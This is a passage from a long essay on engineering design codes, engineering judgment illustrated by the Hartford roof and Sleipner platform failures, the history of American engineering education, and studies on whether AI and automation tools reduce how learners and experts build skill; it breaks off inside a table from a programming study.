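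Codes also make people's work compatible. Before the common load factors, the steel, concrete and timber committees risked adopting different loads, although most buildings mix materials. NASA wrote its standard on safety factors after managers and contractors complained that practice varied so much between its centres that joint projects had to verify identical hardware under different criteria. A shared rule also helps a cautious engineer resist a client who wants something cheaper, because the engineer doesn't have to win the argument every time.

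A shared rule also spreads errors. A designer who misjudges the strength of thick slabs puts only their own buildings at risk, but the same error in a code endangers the buildings of everyone who follows it. It is therefore especially important that somebody remembers what the rule is based on.

Good engineers sometimes go beyond the code. The Wilshire Grand tower in Los Angeles stands on a concrete foundation 5.4 metres thick, and its designers allowed for the size effect before the American code required it. They had to know from something other than the code's rule that the rule was unreliable at that thickness.

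### Keeping the reasons with the rules

One remedy is to publish the reasons alongside the requirements. The ACI prints a commentary with its code and lists the paper explaining the new shear rule, *Development of the One-Way Shear Design Provisions of ACI 318-19* (Kuchma, Wei and colleagues, 2019), as a reference. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) sets its explanations in italics to distinguish them from its 61 numbered requirements.

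The history of the shear rule suggests that this isn't enough. The ACI published the research behind the 1963 formula, and its 2014 code also came with a commentary. Anyone could have found out that the test beams were small, and several people did. But a busy designer had no reason to look, and a committee had no reason to act once somebody had. Commentaries are probably more useful to people who already suspect a problem.

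Teachers can encourage some of that suspicion. *Using Failure Case Studies to Teach Reinforced Concrete Design* (2011) recommends using collapses to teach concrete design, and traces some current shear rules to the two warehouse collapses. A student who knows that story has a reason to ask where a shear formula came from. But the story alone would not have revealed the size effect, which the profession had not yet discovered when the warehouses fell.

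Another approach is to replace detailed instructions with *performance-based* rules, which state what a structure must achieve and let the designer show how it will do so. Because these rules state their purpose directly, it is harder to forget. NASA takes a step in this direction by treating its safety factors as minimums unless an adequate risk assessment justifies lower ones. However, someone has to judge whether the designer's argument is sound. New Zealand adopted a performance-based building code in the early 1990s, and builders then put up thousands of houses that leaked and rotted. The political scientist Peter May blamed weak accountability. Performance-based rules move much of the judgment from the committee that writes the code to the officials who approve each design, and they work badly if those officials lack the skill or time.

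An easier improvement would be to print the range of the evidence next to each rule. If the 1963 formula had come with a note of the depths tested, the designer of a 4-metre slab could have seen at once that the slab was far outside that range. But such a note only helps if it lists the right things, and in 1963 few people thought that depth mattered. Full records of the tests are better protection, for the same reason that a sample of old Fogbank would have been more useful than a longer manual. Aguilar and colleagues could check the old shear rule against the size of each beam because other engineers had collected the original test results, including measurements that the formula's developers had no use for.

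## What does engineering judgment do that calculation cannot?

The designers of the Wilshire Grand's foundation had to work out for themselves that a rule didn't suit their building. Engineers call this *engineering judgment*, which means deciding what to analyse, which model to trust and what is safe enough where no rule settles the matter. In one of the best-known accounts of it, the historian Eugene Ferguson argued that it depends on thinking in pictures, that calculation can't replace it, and that engineering schools were letting it decline.

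### Thinking in pictures

Ferguson (1977), in *The Mind's Eye*, pointed out that the first designers of motorcycles could not calculate where to put the engine, the battery and the fuel tank. The designer of a diesel engine can calculate how thick a wall should be, but chooses the shape of the combustion chamber partly from experience and a sense of form. The designer pictures the machine and imagines it running, then makes a drawing to show the builders what to make, including many choices that no equation determined.

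Words are often a poor substitute for mental pictures. The University of Houston's *Thinking in Pictures* retells a story in which the physicist Richard Feynman, at age 12, told a friend that thinking was just talking to yourself, and the friend asked what words he used for the shape of a crankshaft.

Ferguson's historical evidence came largely from old books of machines. Around 1475 the Italian engineer Francesco di Giorgio drew a hand-worked water pump with two cylinders, and Ferguson found it almost unchanged in books from 1607, 1739 and 1943. Agostino Ramelli began his machine book of 1588 with eight pages arguing that all mechanical arts rest on mathematics, but Ferguson saw no sign that Ramelli had used any to design his machines. Later engineers described working in pictures. When the canal builder James Brindley had a hard problem, he went to bed for up to three days and got up with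 the design in his head.

This shows that many successful designers thought in pictures, but not that people who think in pictures design better, because Ferguson did not look for designers who pictured their machines vividly and failed. Nonverbal knowledge can also be explicit rather than tacit. For centuries, anyone who could read di Giorgio's drawing could copy his pump from it. How to choose which pump to build is harder to put on paper. Ramelli drew about a hundred machines for raising water, many of which met no need anyone had at the time.

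Ferguson blamed the decline of visual thinking on status. Engineering schools welcomed each new numerical technique and dropped subjects such as mechanical drawing because drawing, unlike mathematical analysis, did not look like hard thinking. A federal programme for students to draw historic American machines found the necessary skill only in schools of architecture. He predicted more "silly but costly errors", like the design of express trains that could not run in a snowstorm because a fan sucked snow into the electrical system.

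He developed the argument in his book *Engineering and the Mind's Eye* (1992) and in *How Engineers Lose Touch*, an article drawn from it for Invention & Technology magazine. There he claimed that nearly all engineering failures come from faulty judgment rather than faulty calculation. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape, while for more than two hours an indicator light made it appear shut. The light showed only whether the electric current that opened the valve was on. The designer's mistake, which involved no arithmetic, was to assume that a spring would always close the valve once the current stopped.

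Ferguson did not count failures of each kind, however, and he used "judgment" so broadly that almost any failure could support his argument. For example, he blamed the early faults of the Hubble Space Telescope on an inability to visualise realistic conditions, although they included a wrongly ground mirror and an outdated star chart.

### What the engineer has to judge

The claim is easier to test on particular tasks. No model includes everything, so an engineer has to choose what to put into it and know which loads and kinds of failure it leaves out. When the program produces an answer, the engineer has to notice if it is implausible. The engineer must also decide when to stop checking, since another check is always possible.

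For *Judging for Themselves*, Weedon (2016) watched six engineering students try some of these tasks. They were designing a mount that turns solar panels towards the sun, and wanted it to survive a wind of 100 miles an hour. They calculated that this wind would push on 72.2 square feet of panel with a force of 9.2 pounds. One student said this couldn't be right, and pushed on a marker pen with his finger to show how weak such a force would be. The group found another formula, which gave 2,547 pounds, and decided they had used the wrong equation the first time.

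Weedon agrees with them, but the equation was probably fine. They had used the standard formula for drag,

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, v^2\, C_d\, A ,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of air, $v$ the wind speed, $A$ the area and $C_d$ a number that depends on shape, about 1.2 for a flat panel. With consistent units this gives roughly 2,200 pounds, so a slip in the numbers is more likely. The student's feel for forces was good enough to detect the error but not to locate it.

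The students decided to design for 40 miles an hour instead, partly because they had read that the strongest wind in southern Ontario was 32. Storms there can blow more than twice as hard, yet nobody challenged the figure. The students could feel that 9.2 pounds was absurd because they had pushed things all their lives, but they had no such experience of rare storms.

### The Hartford arena roof

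Early on 18 January 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center Coliseum in Connecticut fell 25 metres to the arena floor under heavy snow. About 5,000 basketball fans had left a few hours earlier. The roof was a *space frame*, a three-dimensional lattice of steel bars, measuring 91 by 110 metres and standing on four legs. Engineers seldom built space frames before computers because designing them by hand was so laborious. According to Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse*, the designers had persuaded the city to buy the computer software by saying it would save half a million dollars in construction.

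The snow squeezed the long bars in the top layer from end to end, and a slender bar under such a load can suddenly bow sideways, or *buckle*. For a simple bar with pinned ends, this happens at a force of

$$P = \frac{\pi^2 E I}{L^2} ,$$

where $E$ measures the stiffness of the steel, $I$ depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section and $L$ is the length between the points that hold it straight. The designers took $L$ as 4.57 metres, because diagonal bars met each top bar near its middle. But these diagonals held the outer bars in one direction only. In the other direction the bars were free over their full 9.14 metres, and doubling $L$ cuts the buckling force to a quarter.

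Martin and Delatte (2001), in *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse*, summarise the city's investigation. The computer model contained only the main bars and applied the roof's load only at the main joints. The investigators thought a model that included the smaller bars and the loads between the joints would have revealed the problem. They calculated that the outer top bars were overloaded by 852% on two sides of the roof and by 213% on the other two. The designers had also estimated the frame's weight at 18 pounds per square foot, when it was 23. The roof fell under a total load of 66 to 73 pounds per square foot, about half of what it should have been able to carry.

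Other experts disagreed about the details. A second firm also blamed gross design errors but thought the bars had twisted rather than bowed. A consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a weld at the scoreboard, and the designers disputed the city's findings.

A hand check that put 4.57 metres into the buckling formula would only have repeated the mistake. The engineer first had to look at the joint and ask which way the bar could still move.

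The designers had another chance to catch the errors when contractors raised the frame and found that it sagged twice as far as the computer had predicted. Sag grows in proportion to load, so the frame's extra weight could explain about 28% more sag, but not 100%. A few minutes' arithmetic would have shown that something else was wrong. The designers replied that such differences were to be expected from a simplified theory. The city had also skipped its usual review by an outside engineer, which the investigators believed would probably have found the errors.

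### The Sleipner platform

Sleipner A was a Norwegian gas platform with a concrete base 110 metres high, made of 24 hollow cells. On 23 August 1991 its builders were lowering the base into a fjord so that they could fit the deck, when a wall gave way. The base sank within 18 minutes, at a total cost of about $700 million. The wall belonged to a *tricell*, a small triangular gap between the cells. The tricell was open at the top, so seawater filled it and pressed outwards on its walls.

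The design firm hired Michael Collins, the engineer whose group later broke the 4-metre slab, to help explain the failure. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) reports that the wall failed under about 65 metres of water. It needed to hold 70 metres with a safety factor of 1.5, so it should have lasted until 105 metres.

The designers' computer model divided the structure into 23,000 small pieces, or *finite elements*, and calculated the forces on each. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that Statoil, the platform's operator, found that the calculated shear forces in the area that failed were 47% below the correct values. Later accounts put the shortfall at 43% or 45%.

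This time a hand check would have exposed the wrong number. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise for engineers who use such software, treats the wall as a beam held at both ends. Water presses evenly along it, so by symmetry each end carries half the load:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho g h\,\ell ,$$

where $\rho$ is now the density of seawater, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $h$ the depth of water and $\ell$ the length of the wall between its supports. With 70 metres of water and the 5-metre wall in the exercise, $V$ is about 1,760 kilonewtons for each metre of height. A model with Statoil's error would give about 930. NAFEMS concludes that the designers apparently never did this sum.

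But the calculation might not have saved the platform. The Norwegian code's shear formula, which drew on the same American rules that gave wrong results for thick slabs, predicted that the wall would hold until the water reached 120 metres. A designer with the right force could therefore have followed the code and still approved the wall. Oil & Gas Journal reports that Statoil's investigators also thought correct forces would not have been enough, because the joint needed a separate analysis.

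Finding every flaw in the software would have taken too long, so engineers designed the replacement by hand, using methods from the slide-rule era. The replacement worked, though its builders also made the walls thicker and tested sections at full scale.

Adding more steel to the wall as a crude precaution might have saved the first platform. The steel stirrups stopped just below the point where the wall failed. Collins and colleagues calculated that extending them higher would have let the wall withstand about 20 metres more water, enough for the planned depth but not for the full safety margin. For *Resonating Cultures* (2004), Wackers interviewed two engineers from the design firm who remembered a proposal to put some steel at every level. Their colleagues rejected it because it would add cost and weight, and because they trusted the computer's results.

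### Was it bad judgment?

Wackers argues that the Sleipner designers made no error that anyone could have recognised at the time. An outside reviewer had warned them that some of the finite elements were badly shaped. The designers had consultants check all the distorted elements, corrected some and decided that the ones in the tricells were harmless. Their software handbook allowed angles to be off by up to 45 degrees, and these were off by 13 and 26. An earlier platform had used similar elements without trouble. A professor told Wackers that any second-year student with a slide rule would have spotted the wrong forces, but Wackers thinks they were obvious only in hindsight.

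"No error" goes too far, since the half-the-load sum required no knowledge gained from the sinking. But Wackers does show that experienced engineers examined the suspect part of the model and misjudged it, which is a difficulty for Ferguson's argument. Better judgment might have prevented the loss, but so might a fixed rule requiring a hand check of the main forces.

After any failure, investigators can find a choice that turned out badly and call it poor judgment. To test Ferguson's claim fairly, they would need judgments that people recorded before the outcome, including warnings that were not followed by a failure. The measurements of sag at Hartford meet part of this requirement, because inspectors reported them years before the collapse. A newspaper story that ironworkers had vowed never to enter the finished arena is weaker evidence, because it appeared four months after the collapse.

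Ferguson's best example of practical judgment has a similar weakness. In the 1980s General Electric designed a new refrigerator compressor and cut short its tests. A technician with thirty years in the laboratory said the test machines had not failed but "didn't look right", pointing to discoloured metal and worn bearings. Managers ignored him, and the company later replaced more than a million compressors at a cost of about $450 million. Ferguson doesn't say how often such technicians doubted machines that went on to work perfectly.

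### When to trust a feeling

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when expert intuition deserves trust. Kahneman was known for documenting its errors, and Klein for studying its successes among fire commanders. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough for the signs an expert notices to reliably predict what will happen, and that the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel sure when neither condition holds. A professional's intuition may also be sound for some tasks and not for others.

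The compressor technician probably met both conditions. Overheating leaves visible marks, and laboratory tests soon show which machines break. Engineers can also develop a reliable sense of how much a frame should weigh or sag if they regularly estimate these values and then see the measurements.

Engineers rarely get feedback on their judgments of an unusual structure's strength, however, because safety factors keep many badly analysed structures standing. The earlier platform's survival showed the Sleipner team that the structure had been strong enough, but not whether the distorted elements in its analysis had given accurate forces. The engineers who overestimated the strength of the 4-metre slab in Toronto had the same problem.

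A feeling that something is wrong still deserves more attention than a feeling that all is well, because a false alarm wastes only a few hours of checking. The designers at Hartford trusted their feeling that all was well, and the roof collapsed.

Engineers can also create feedback for themselves by writing down a rough answer before running the program, or by trying the software on a problem with a known solution. In the NAFEMS exercise, the hand calculation had already given the exact shear force. Even with the finest mesh, one common way of reading that force from the model gave answers that differed by about 20% depending on which side of the joint the engineer used. An engineer who has tried this once has a better idea of when to stop refining a model and check it another way.

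Some teachers are trying to bring back the skills whose loss Ferguson regretted. *Integrating Visual Thinking into Design Education* (Povinelli, 2025) describes courses in which students sketch, build models by hand and keep a notebook of blank pages. The study relies on observation, interviews and surveys, which can show how students respond but not whether they make fewer design errors. A stricter test would give students computer results, some with planted mistakes, and count how many mistakes they catch and how many correct results they reject.

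In the 1960s, the British engineer Alfred Pugsley proposed that the chief engineer of a pioneering project should have a "sparring partner". Ferguson, in Invention & Technology, describes this person as a senior engineer with nearly all the information the chief has, time to study the design and enough standing that the chief could not ignore the criticism. Such a person might well have questioned the bracing at Hartford. Pugsley also warned that a whole profession can adopt a faulty doctrine, and a sparring partner who had learned the same doctrine would be unlikely to object.

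## What changed when engineering education moved from the shop to engineering science?

An American engineer of 1850 had usually learned the trade from another engineer, on a canal or in a machine shop. By 1970 young engineers were learning it from professors, many of whom had never worked outside a university. Ferguson blamed this change for a decline in judgment. The change also gave engineers the theory they needed for jet engines and nuclear power, a benefit that is easier to demonstrate than a decline in judgment.

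### Learning on the canal and in the shop

In the 1790s the United States had no engineering schools and very few engineers. *European Contributions to American Engineering Education* (Seely, 1999) describes how Loammi Baldwin, a cabinetmaker and surveyor, took on a 27-mile canal in Massachusetts. The bed leaked, and the levels were off by 41 feet over one six-mile stretch. The company called in William Weston, who had no formal schooling but had worked on British canals. In eight weeks he taught Baldwin to seal the bed with clay and use better surveying instruments.

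Many more people trained on the Erie Canal, which opened in 1825. John Jervis joined the project in 1817 as an axeman, and within a year he was carrying the surveyors' measuring rod. He took charge of 17 miles of the canal in 1819 and 50 miles by 1823. Each job let his superiors see whether he was ready for the next. In the winters he read mathematics, mechanics and hydraulics, so even a model apprentice learned partly from books.

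Jervis trained younger men the same way, but in 1830 he complained that many engineers had never asked the reasons for what they did, "or its applicability to other situations". Aircraft engineers later had the same problem with the safety factor of 1.5, which they could use without knowing where it stopped being valid.

Mechanical engineers learned in machine shops. Only seven American schools offered degrees in the subject in 1874, with about 30 graduates that year, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Frederick Taylor's Apprenticeship*. In the shop, an apprentice worked from drawings and found out which parts were hard to cast or cut, which the drawings didn't show. A later General Electric course for machinists lasted four years of 2,537 hours each, according to a company description reproduced by the Schenectady Digital History Archive. The company taught drawing as a "shop language"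 because designers seldom met the people who built their machines.

### Shop culture and school culture

The historian Monte Calvert called the two sides of the argument over training *shop culture* and *school culture*. Shop men thought an engineer should start by making things under a practitioner's supervision, while school men wanted a grounding in mathematics and science first. Johnson (2008), in *The Evolution of Professional Associations, Engineering Education and Information Literacy*, quotes Calvert's dates for the conflict, which began in the late 1860s, grew sharper in the 1880s, and ended after 1905 with the schools more or less in control. In 1870 fewer than one engineer in nine had a college degree. The country had four engineering schools in 1860, 85 in 1880 and 126 by 1918.

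Practitioners and colleges were also arguing about status, because both wanted to decide who could put "M.E." (mechanical engineer) after their name. Some practitioners looked down on the social background of college men. Shop apprenticeships attracted the sons of wealthy families, and a Delaware newspaper remarked in 1871 that these young men put on overalls every day but didn't expect to remain journeymen. So when shop men insisted that only a shop could make an engineer, they were defending both a real skill and their power to choose their own successors. Sinclair, in *Local History and National Culture*, warns that histories like Calvert's mostly describe the profession's leaders, so ordinary engineers may not have divided so neatly into shop and college camps.

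Colleges kept much of the shop training. At the new technical institutes, such as Worcester Polytechnic in Massachusetts, students spent most of the day in a machine shop. Worcester's students worked beside real machinists, and the school advised them to spend 15 months in industry before their final year. Other colleges gave the shop less time, but all engineering students, even those in electrical engineering, learned to draw and survey. Some students rode on steam locomotives to measure the engines' efficiency. Colleges expected their teachers to have practised as engineers, and many went back to industry in the summer.

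Some of this teaching was poor. Texas A&M admitted students with a ninth-grade education and taught them carpentry and blacksmithing without any theory. In *Study of Engineering Education*, Mann (1918) wanted colleges to teach theory and practice together, and devoted a chapter to shopwork as one of the problems they had to solve.

French engineers learned theory first. The École Polytechnique, founded in 1794, treated mathematics and science as the common basis of all technical work. Its graduates entered the service of the state, which could give them practical experience on its own projects. The American military academy at West Point copied much of the French system from 1817, and 231 of its first 940 graduates worked as civil engineers at some point. But most American employers were private companies that wanted graduates who could start work at once, so colleges had a reason to keep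 their shops. Maurice Caullery, a French scientist who toured American universities, thought the first-year engineering students very weak but conceded that American engineers had all the qualities their employers asked of them. Evidently, training could start with either theory or practice and produce competent engineers, as long as they learned the other somewhere.

### The case for theory

Robert Thurston, who ran mechanical engineering at Cornell from 1885, cut the time students spent mastering machine tools and gave more time to calculation. He assumed that graduates would finish their training on the job, so employers would have to provide the apprenticeship after college. Palmer Ricketts, president of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, complained in 1893 that colleges were turning out surveyors and mechanics instead of engineers. Most colleges changed little, however.

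New technology strengthened the reformers' case. In the 1890s the builders of the Niagara Falls hydroelectric station relied on Swiss and German engineers, because few Americans knew enough mathematics and physics to design its alternating-current machinery.

After the First World War, engineers trained in Europe brought engineering theory to the United States. Theodore von Kármán, a Hungarian, taught the mathematics of airflow at the California Institute of Technology. Harald Westergaard, a Dane, worked out theories of how road slabs behave and calculated the stresses in large dams. The most influential was Stephen Timoshenko, a Russian who arrived in 1922, ran a summer school for teachers of mechanics and wrote textbooks that colleges used across the country.

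Timoshenko found that most of his American students had never tested a material to measure how it stretched, and that they knew nothing about metal fatigue. This suggests that the old colleges had gaps in practical teaching as well as in theory. Their students had spent years around machines without learning some of the most useful facts about the materials in them.

Vibration, one of Timoshenko's subjects, is a good example of what theory could add. Suppose a machine of mass $m$ stands on a springy mount of stiffness $k$ and turns at $\omega$ radians a second, and that a slight imbalance pushes it from side to side with a force of up to $F$. Ignoring friction, it moves to each side by

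$$x = \frac{F}{\lvert k - m\omega^2\rvert}.$$

Stiffening the mount, the obvious cure for a shaking machine, can make the shaking worse. If $m\omega^2$ is 1.8 times $k$, a mount that is 60% stiffer reduces the difference between the two terms from $0.8k$ to $0.2k$, and the machine shakes four times as far. A softer mount would have helped, and so would a much stiffer one. A mechanic could find this out by trial and error on a small pump, but the trials might destroy a large turbine.

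### What the Grinter report asked for

After the Second World War, engineers envied the physicists, who had filled many of the leading posts in the atomic bomb and radar projects and taken most of the credit. Frederick Terman rebuilt the engineering curriculum at Stanford around mathematics and science so that this wouldn't happen again. In 1952 the American Society for Engineering Education set up a committee under L. E. Grinter to review the whole field. The committee collected comments from 122 committees at individual colleges before publishing its final report in 1955.

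Grinter's committee argued that science and mathematics would prepare students for rapid change better than courses on particular technologies. It proposed giving about a quarter of the curriculum to mathematics and basic science, about a quarter to engineering sciences such as thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, about a quarter to engineering analysis and design, and most of the rest to the humanities and social studies. It proposed that schools first cut courses that mainly taught manual skills.

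Colleges eagerly adopted the scientific half of this plan, and by the mid-1960s they were teaching engineering science nationwide. In 1960 Purdue University closed the summer surveying camp that its civil engineers had attended since 1914. The design half fared much worse. In *The other re-engineering of engineering education, 1900-1965* (1999), Seely traces how colleges altered the reformers' plans as they carried them out. By the 1960s, two of those reformers, Solomon Cady Hollister of Cornell and Eric Walker of Penn State, were unhappy with how far the new courses had moved away from real design problems.

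Money probably explains much of the difference. The armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission paid for research in engineering science on a scale that colleges had never seen. Seely reports, in an essay for the National Academy of Engineering's *Educating the Engineer of 2020* (2005), that the federal government funded more than 70% of university research. Colleges began to expect engineering teachers to have doctorates and stopped expecting industry experience. Grinter's plan gave design a quarter of the timetable, but design had no funder as rich. The incentives have lasted. *A Makeover for Engineering Education*, in Issues in Science and Technology, complains that universities still judge engineering professors largely by the standards of science faculties.

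### How much did students lose?

By the late 1960s practising engineers were complaining that graduates couldn't solve practical problems and that their professors spoke a different language. In 1964 Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Big Ferment in Engineering Education* quoted Dale Corson, Cornell's engineering dean, who wanted great engineers to teach design. The magazine pointed out that a college would have to pay them a great engineer's salary.

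These complaints deserve some weight because some came from reformers who had campaigned for theory. But engineers had complained about graduates for decades, and their complaints sometimes conflicted. Ricketts thought graduates were too much like mechanics. In a 1920s survey, one engineer urged colleges to get rid of "all so-called practical work". Nostalgia for manual skill is also older than engineering science. Lerman's *Training Children, Imagining Industrial Adulthoods* describes late nineteenth-century professors already mourning the "Yankee whittling boy".

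Employers also have a financial interest, because when a college drops its shop, they have to pay for the training it used to provide. They will therefore object even if the graduates end up better engineers after five years. The complaints describe new graduates and give little evidence of how good those graduates eventually became. A comparison of the designs that similar students produced before and after the change would settle the argument.

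It is clearer which lessons disappeared from the classroom. Students who draw a part, machine it and find that it doesn't fit get the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needs. A thermodynamics problem set also gives prompt feedback, but only on whether the student solved the equations correctly, because somebody else has already decided what to include in the problem.

### Bringing practice back

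One remedy predated the Grinter report. Herman Schneider, a civil engineer who had worked his way through Lehigh University, looked up the records of its other graduates and found that most of those who showed marked ability early in their careers had also worked while studying. In 1906 he started the first *cooperative* programme at the University of Cincinnati, in which 27 students alternated between college and paid work in industry. His evidence was weak, since students with the energy to do both might have done well anyway.

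Cooperative education spread, but in engineering it stopped growing. In the same National Academy of Engineering volume, Thomas Akins of Georgia Tech counts about 34,000 cooperative students in engineering and engineering technology in both 1989 and 2004. He suggests that some universities never fully accepted such programmes because of their "blue-collar" associations. If so, the prejudice had reversed since the 1870s, when some shop men looked down on college graduates.

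Colleges also put design back into the curriculum, most often as a final-year project. ABET, the usual accreditor of American engineering degrees, defines design as a decision-making process. Weedon argues that judgment can't be taught directly, so teachers have to put students in situations that call for it. The students he watched, who lowered their design wind speed from 100 to 40 miles an hour, were in one of these design courses. One of them reminded the others that they only had to design the solar mount, not build it, so they practised making a decision but would never see how the mount held up in wind.

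In the late 1990s ABET introduced new rules, called *Engineering Criteria 2000* or EC2000. Earlier rules had concentrated on what colleges taught, while the new ones listed eleven things graduates should be able to do, including designing a system, working in a team and communicating well. In *Engineering Change* (2006), Lisa Lattuca, Patrick Terenzini and J. Fredericks Volkwein studied the effects by comparing graduates of 1994 and 2004 from 40 institutions. The later graduates rated their abilities higher on all nine outcomes measured. The largest gain was in awareness of the social and global side of engineering, and the smallest in applying mathematics and science.

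That small gain is still useful evidence, because critics had feared that the new subjects would crowd out the old ones. But the graduates rated their own abilities, and the class of 1994 had to remember what they could do ten years earlier. Someone who has since met harder problems may remember being less able than they were. The study can't show whether the later graduates made better design decisions.

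The CDIO programme, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and three Swedish universities started around 2000, goes further in bringing back the shop. The letters stand for "conceive, design, implement, operate". A college that follows it gives students at least two projects in which they design and build something, so they find out whether it works. Colleges rate their own progress against the programme's standards. These ratings help them plan but are poor evidence that their graduates are better engineers.

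MIT has also opened a student workshop. Each student there gets 12 hours of training and makes a torch from raw metal, according to MIT News' *Edgerton Student Shop*. That is far less than General Electric's 10,000 hours, but an engineer doesn't need a machinist's speed or accuracy. Twelve hours may be enough to learn that a part can be easy to draw and hard to make. Students who want more can become apprentices, as the university calls them. MIT MechE's *Welcome to the “most wicked” apprentice program on campus* describes how these undergraduates improve their own skills by helping younger students in the laboratory of a design course.

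### The apprenticeship that survived in law

In the nineteenth century the American Society of Civil Engineers admitted engineers as full members only after they had spent five years in responsible charge of work. Its president said in 1873 that the society "was not a school for training young engineers". It relied on employers to train them and then judged the result.

State licensing laws, beginning with Wyoming's in 1907, made a similar requirement legally binding. In most states a candidate for a professional engineer's licence now needs an accredited degree, passes in two examinations and about four years of increasingly responsible experience, usually under a licensed engineer. Other engineers have to vouch for the candidate's work. Many states let candidates take the second examination early but still require the full four years, so passing it doesn't replace experience.

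This apprenticeship covers only part of the profession, because a licence matters most to engineers who offer their services to the public, such as the designers of bridges and buildings. Many states exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer, so the designers of General Electric's failed compressor could have worked their whole careers without a licence.

The requirement also measures time more easily than learning. A supervisor may explain every decision or may assign routine calculations for four years, and can also pass on bad habits. References from other engineers catch some of this, but referees trained in the same office may share the habits. The required time also varies by state, and California accepts two years from someone with an accredited degree. The usual four years, like the aircraft safety factor of 1.5, is a figure practitioners find reasonable, and it would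 be hard to say what candidates learn in the fourth year that they hadn't learned by the end of the third.

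## Do tools that do the work keep learners from gaining judgment?

Most states expect a future professional engineer to spend about four years in junior jobs, which depends on there being useful work for juniors to do. Beginners usually get the easier parts of an expert's job, such as routine calculations and first drafts, and an expert corrects their work. Software often takes over the same parts first. Ferguson warned that reliance on computers was weakening engineers' judgment, and AI tools can now do far more of a beginner's job than the programs he had in mind.

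Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, describes how this training works in law firms. A junior lawyer drafts a memorandum, a senior lawyer marks it up heavily, and the junior revises it. If the senior lawyer gets the draft from an AI tool instead, the client gets the memorandum sooner and pays less. But the junior doesn't make the choices in the draft or learn which of them were wrong. The firm may not notice the loss for ten years, when it needs someone new to mark up drafts.

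Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, turns this worry into an economic model. In the model, a novice who works for an expert becomes as skilled as that expert, so growth depends on how many novices the best experts take on. An expert who runs three projects with four novices on each trains 12 people. A tool that halves the novices needed per project raises output at once, but the expert then trains only six people. If the tool also saves enough time for the expert to run six projects, the number stays at 12.

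The other six novices may still find jobs, but with weaker experts, whose weaker methods they later pass on. So the damage can occur even if the number of entry-level jobs doesn't fall. Novices would pay to stay with the best experts, but their wages can't go below zero and they can't borrow against skills they don't yet have. Ide cites early evidence that junior employment has weakened in occupations exposed to AI. Nobody has yet tracked whom the displaced juniors learn from instead.

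### Surgeons who rarely got to operate

Surgical robots had this effect without doing any of the surgeon's thinking. In open surgery, the surgeon needs extra hands, so a trainee helps from the start and gradually takes on more. With a robot, the surgeon controls the instruments from a console and can do nearly all of the operation alone. The surgeon could let the trainee take the controls, but the operation would take longer.

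Matthew Beane, who studies how people learn at work, compared training in open and robotic surgery for *Shadow Learning* (2018). He spent two years observing at five hospitals and interviewed people at 13 more. Trainees learned open surgery well by the approved method, doing a little more each time, but that method failed for robotic surgery. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that trainees on the robot got "ten to twenty times less practice".

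A few trainees became competent anyway, by means that their hospitals tolerated but didn't approve. Beane's doctoral thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, describes three. In premature specialisation, trainees concentrated on robots early, at the expense of general training. In abstract rehearsal, they practised on simulators and watched recordings. In undersupervised struggle, they took on operations near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Beane found that each practice helped the trainee but had unwanted effects on the profession. Undersupervised struggle also removed the correction that an apprenticeship adds to practice.

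Beane's evidence is much stronger on lost practice than on the results for patients. It also comes from leading teaching hospitals, where trainees may have had more opportunities than elsewhere.

### Can experts lose a skill they already have?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, then used it only on some days. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% (of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (of 648).

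All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and they averaged 27.6 years of experience, so the study is about keeping a skill rather than gaining one. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI. Researchers have reported similar over-reliance on automation in aviation.

The detection rate could also have fallen because the patients were different or the doctors were hurried. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations as before. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either their own detection had fallen too far for the AI to make up the difference, or something else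 had changed.

Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall.

Okumura and colleagues found no such decline in a longer study, which followed doctors at a single centre for three years and covered more than 4,700 examinations. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, detection without AI held steady among doctors who started with low rates and improved among those who started with high ones. The research team included developers of the AI system, so an independent repetition would be valuable. The Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, according to the editorial, but the Polish study included only experienced doctors.

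### Fifty-two programmers and a new library

A randomised trial avoids the problem of changing patients. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for running several jobs at once. None had used it before. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks. Half could ask an AI assistant, which could write the full solution, and the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

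The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and did not finish significantly faster. The difference in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into a median of three errors while working, compared with one for the AI group, and had to work out what each error meant.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used it:

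| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
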